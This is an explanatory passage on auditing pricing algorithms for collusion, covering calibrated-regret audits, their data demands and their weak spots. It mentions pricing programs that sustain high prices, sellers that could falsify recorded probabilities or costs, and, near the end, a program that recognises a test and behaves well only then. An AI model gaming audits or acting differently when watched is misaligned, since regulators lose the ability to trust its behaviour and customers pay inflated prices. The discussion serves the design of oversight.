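California's Assembly Bill 325 has applied to every industry since January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price that the algorithm recommends.

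The California law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint under the state's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, the requirement Harrington identified as an obstacle in federal law. The plaintiff must still eventually prove an agreement or coercion. But a plaintiff who gets past the first stage can usually demand internal documents, which might include the reward function and training records.

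The two kettle shops would be safe under both laws. New York's law doesn't cover kettles. In California, there would be no common algorithm if each shop had its own program. If both had bought the same program from one supplier, and it read the other shop's prices from the web, there might be a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still need to prove an agreement or coercion, so two owners who had never been in contact could go on charging €18.

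## Checking compliance from price data

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that those two shops would probably fail. The audit uses records of the prices a seller charged and the quantities it sold, so the authority does not need the reward function, the code or evidence of contact between sellers. The authority could require all pricing software to keep passing the audit.

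### Regret and calibrated regret

*Regret* is the extra profit per period that a seller would have earned by charging one other price throughout, with its rivals' prices unchanged. *Calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, allows a separate replacement for each price the seller charged. Let $u_t(p)$ be the profit in period $t$ at price $p$, $p_t$ the price the seller charged, and $T$ the number of periods:

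$$\text{regret} = \max_{p'} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(p') - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

$$\text{calibrated regret} = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

Here σ is a replacement rule, such as "€15 instead of €18, and no change to €12".

Suppose the kettle shop can also charge €12, and on some days only bargain-hunters come in. The shop knows each morning which kind of day it will be. The rival charges €18 throughout. The shop's actual profits are in bold:

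| Day | Customers | Profit at €12 | Profit at €15 | Profit at €18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 90 | 200 | **160** |
| 2 | Ordinary | 90 | 200 | **160** |
| 3 | Bargain-hunters | **60** | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 90 | 200 | **160** |
| 5 | Bargain-hunters | **60** | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | Bargain-hunters | **60** | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 450 | 630 | 480 |

The shop earned €660, more than it would have earned by charging any single price throughout, so it has no regret. But charging €15 instead of €18 on the three ordinary days would have added €120, so its calibrated regret is €20 a day. Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an audit based on ordinary regret would miss some collusion.

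Both measures count only same-day profit. A program that values future profit may have stayed at €18 to avoid a price war, but the audit still counts the €40 a day the program gave up. In effect, the audit treats every seller as if its discount factor were zero.

### Running the audit

For each period, the seller records the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The audit has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, because nobody observes those sales. For each price, it divides sales by the price's probability in periods when the seller charged it, counts zero in all other periods, and averages the results. If the shop charges €15 with probability 10% and sells 40 kettles when it does, the audit counts 400 on about one day in ten and zero on the rest, which averages 40. The estimate is very noisy if the seller rarely charges a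 price and impossible if it never does, so the 2024 audit requires a minimum probability for every price.

The authority needs only a range for the seller's cost. It finds the cost in that range at which calibrated regret is lowest, and uses that figure. For the six days above:

| Assumed cost per kettle | Calibrated regret per day |
|---|---|
| €10 (the true cost) | €20.00 |
| €11 | €10.00 |
| €11.79 | €2.14 |
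| €12 | €3.00 |
| €13 | €17.00 |

If the authority knows that a kettle costs the shop at most €11, the shop's figure is €10. If the cost could be as high as €13, the figure is only €2.14. It never reaches zero, because the shop's low prices make a cost above €11.79 implausible, since at such a cost it would have earned more by charging the bargain-hunters €15.

The authority also chooses a target, r. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for error is at most 2r. With enough data, a seller whose true calibrated regret is at most r will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The number of periods needed is

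$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

where k is the number of prices on the list, p̄ the highest price, α the accepted chance of error and π the minimum probability of each price.

Suppose the shop goes back to two prices, €15 and €18, and draws a price separately for each of its 50 visitors a day. Its rival charges €15, so the shop would rather charge €15 too, and it loses money when it experiments with €18. The target is €0.20 per visitor (€10 a day) and α is 5%.

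| Minimum probability of each price | Profit lost, out of €120 a day | Visitors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €8.00 | 40 million |
| 5% | €4.00 | 145 million |
| 1% | €0.80 | 3.4 billion |

The shop would need more than 2,000 years to collect enough data for even the first row, while an online marketplace with a million visitors a day would need only 40 days. The formula is a worst-case bound, but the audit's margin for error is conservative in the same way, so even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need at least a quarter of this data to pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the method is better suited to online markets with frequent sales.

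A longer price list makes experimenting more expensive. With the 15 prices in Calvano and colleagues' market, a minimum probability of 1% for each price would mean choosing at random 15% of the time.

### Prices the seller never tried

The 2025 paper removes the requirement to try every price. A competitive seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, or may always charge €2.99 and never €3.00, and the original audit could not pass such a seller unless the seller changed its program. Many sellers also have no record of their price probabilities. If those probabilities change slowly, the authority can estimate them from how often each price appears, but some prices won't appear.

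The new audit uses *pessimistic calibrated regret*, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data. It assumes that raising the price never increases sales. For a price the seller never charged, the audit assumes the same sales as at the nearest lower price the seller did charge. If the seller never charged a lower price, the audit assumes that every customer would have bought.

For example, if the shop sells 24 kettles a day at €15 and never tries €16, the audit assumes that it would have sold 24 at €16 too. That would have earned €144 instead of €120, which adds €24 a day to the shop's pessimistic regret. The shop can clear itself by occasionally charging €16 and showing that it sells fewer.

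A shop that has only ever charged €18 doesn't benefit from lacking data on other prices, because the audit assumes that all 50 visitors would have bought at €15, for a profit of €250 instead of €160. The audit is useful against programs like Asker and colleagues', which a ban on reward–punishment schemes would miss, because the result doesn't depend on why a program failed to undercut its rival.

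### Why a colluding program should fail

Hartline and colleagues argue that a good program can always pass the audit. Researchers have known since the 2000s how to build learning algorithms whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero whatever rivals do. A firm using another good program can occasionally set random prices to produce the data needed for the audit. A program whose calibrated regret persists misses profits that could be found using its own data, so Hartline and colleagues think firms would lose little if the law banned such programs.

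Colluding programs should fail the compliance check because high prices can't last if *every* seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero. Prices then approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller who knows the price it is about to charge could earn more that period by charging another. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) applies this to two identical firms with Calvano and colleagues' demand formula. The highest prices on the list earn less than some lower price whatever the rival charges, so both programs learn to drop them. The next highest prices then become bad choices for the same reason, and so on down the list, until both firms are almost always within two price steps of the competitive price. In Calvano and colleagues' market, that means at most about 1.55, well below the 1.775 that Q-learning programs typically reached.

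Without calibration, this guarantee no longer holds. Nisan and Zerah constructed programs that had no ordinary regret but kept prices arbitrarily high in a version of the market where every customer has to buy. In their simulations, two standard no-regret algorithms reached the competitive price. But the 2025 paper shows that a seller can manipulate a rival's algorithm into charging high prices if it belongs to a common class of no-regret algorithms, while neither seller has lasting ordinary regret.

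Nisan and Zerah explain that the result does not apply to Q-learning because the algorithm also takes future profits into account, so it can avoid a price cut that would increase profit today.

### High prices without threats

The guarantee holds only if every seller passes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies markets where only one does. Suppose the cheaper of two sellers wins every sale, production costs nothing and nobody pays more than 1. One seller draws a random price between 0 and 1 each period and never reacts to anything. The other uses an algorithm with no calibrated regret. If the second seller charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 0.5. Customers then pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to 0.

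The first seller can do better by choosing its random prices from a different distribution. In the researchers' calculations, the best distribution raised the average price to about 0.74. Neither seller threatens the other, and each would gain at most a negligible amount by switching to a different program.

The 2025 paper correctly replies that the audit would catch the first seller, which earns 0.125 per period in the simple example when it could have earned almost 0.5 by always charging slightly less than its rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that prices become competitive if neither seller has calibrated regret. But the first seller might be outside the authority's jurisdiction, or too small to produce enough data. The second seller would then pass the audit honestly and still profit from the high price.

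How much one compliant seller helps depends on the size of the market. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied the same kind of market with N sellers whose strategies start in equilibrium. If a seller earning no more than the median profit switches to a strategy with no ordinary regret, the average price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N. This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, which hardly constrains them, and 0.33 with ten. If any five of the ten switch, the limit is about 0.09. But if the other sellers' programs adapt to a single switch, the price can stay high regardless of the number of sellers.

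### What the records can hide

Uncertainty about costs is the most serious weakness. In the 2025 paper, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the most regret allowed were 0.006, the seller would fail if the authority knew its cost, but pass if the authority considered 0.3 plausible, even though the program had the correct cost and nobody had lied.

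The paper proposes investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and perhaps requiring software suppliers to log the costs that sellers enter. This reintroduces some of the work needed for a competitive-price benchmark, though a range is easier to establish than an exact figure. The paper also acknowledges that sellers could deliberately act as if their costs were higher, or ignore information that would lead them to lower prices. It treats this as an old problem that also exists without algorithms.

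A seller could also collude only part of the time. With a target of €10 a day, a seller that gives up €40 on a quarter of its days has an average regret of €10, so it would probably pass. Halving the target would catch it but require four times as much data.

The length of a period matters too, as it did for the discount factor. If the shop sets one price a month and its rival reacts the next day, undercutting lowers the month's profit, so the shop has no regret. But with one observation a month, it would take far too long to collect enough data to pass. A seller might also falsify the probabilities it records. Hartline and colleagues suggest that the seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from those probabilities.

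The audit allows demand to change in any way between periods, because it compares prices under each period's own demand. But it assumes one fixed cost for the whole record. If the wholesale price rises and an honest shop raises its own price, there may be no single cost that makes both prices look right. The authority could audit the periods before and after the rise separately, but each would need enough data.

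The audit can also penalise sensible planning. If a shop prices its kettles at €18 to save the last 20 for tomorrow's fair, it gives up €60 today, and the audit counts that €60 as regret.

### Who bears the burden

A seller can fail the audit without colluding. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, compares a seller who deliberately leads the market to high prices with one who charges a high price out of ignorance. The audit can't distinguish them, and Hartline calls both non-competitive without settling whether either is colluding. The 2025 paper argues that it is acceptable to fail sellers whose algorithms optimise badly, because firms buy pricing software to raise profits and good algorithms are readily available. That is reasonable for a large online retailer, but less so for a small shop with a fixed price list and too few customers to prove compliance.

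A safe harbour would be gentler, because sellers who passed would be protected from prosecution and failing would not in itself be illegal. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, recommend this along with closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and pooled data. They prove that in some games, broad classes of learning algorithms unavoidably generate information that is valuable to the players, and conclude that a ban on all implicit communication between programs would also apply to competitive ones. Their proof uses specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

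| | Inspecting the reward | Auditing price data |
|---|---|---|
| The firm provides | Reward code, simulator, training records | Prices, probabilities and sales |
| Main cost to the firm | Exposing trade secrets | Profit lost to random prices |
| The authority needs | Experts, and perhaps computing power for retraining | A cost range and a great deal of data |
| When it can start | Before the program is in use | After many sales |
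| What it reveals | What training favoured | Whether the seller missed profits it could have earned |

The price audit works the same way for a table of values, a neural network or a language model. Hartline and colleagues also prefer it to laboratory tests, because a program could recognise a test and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. However, customers pay the high prices while the authority collects its data.
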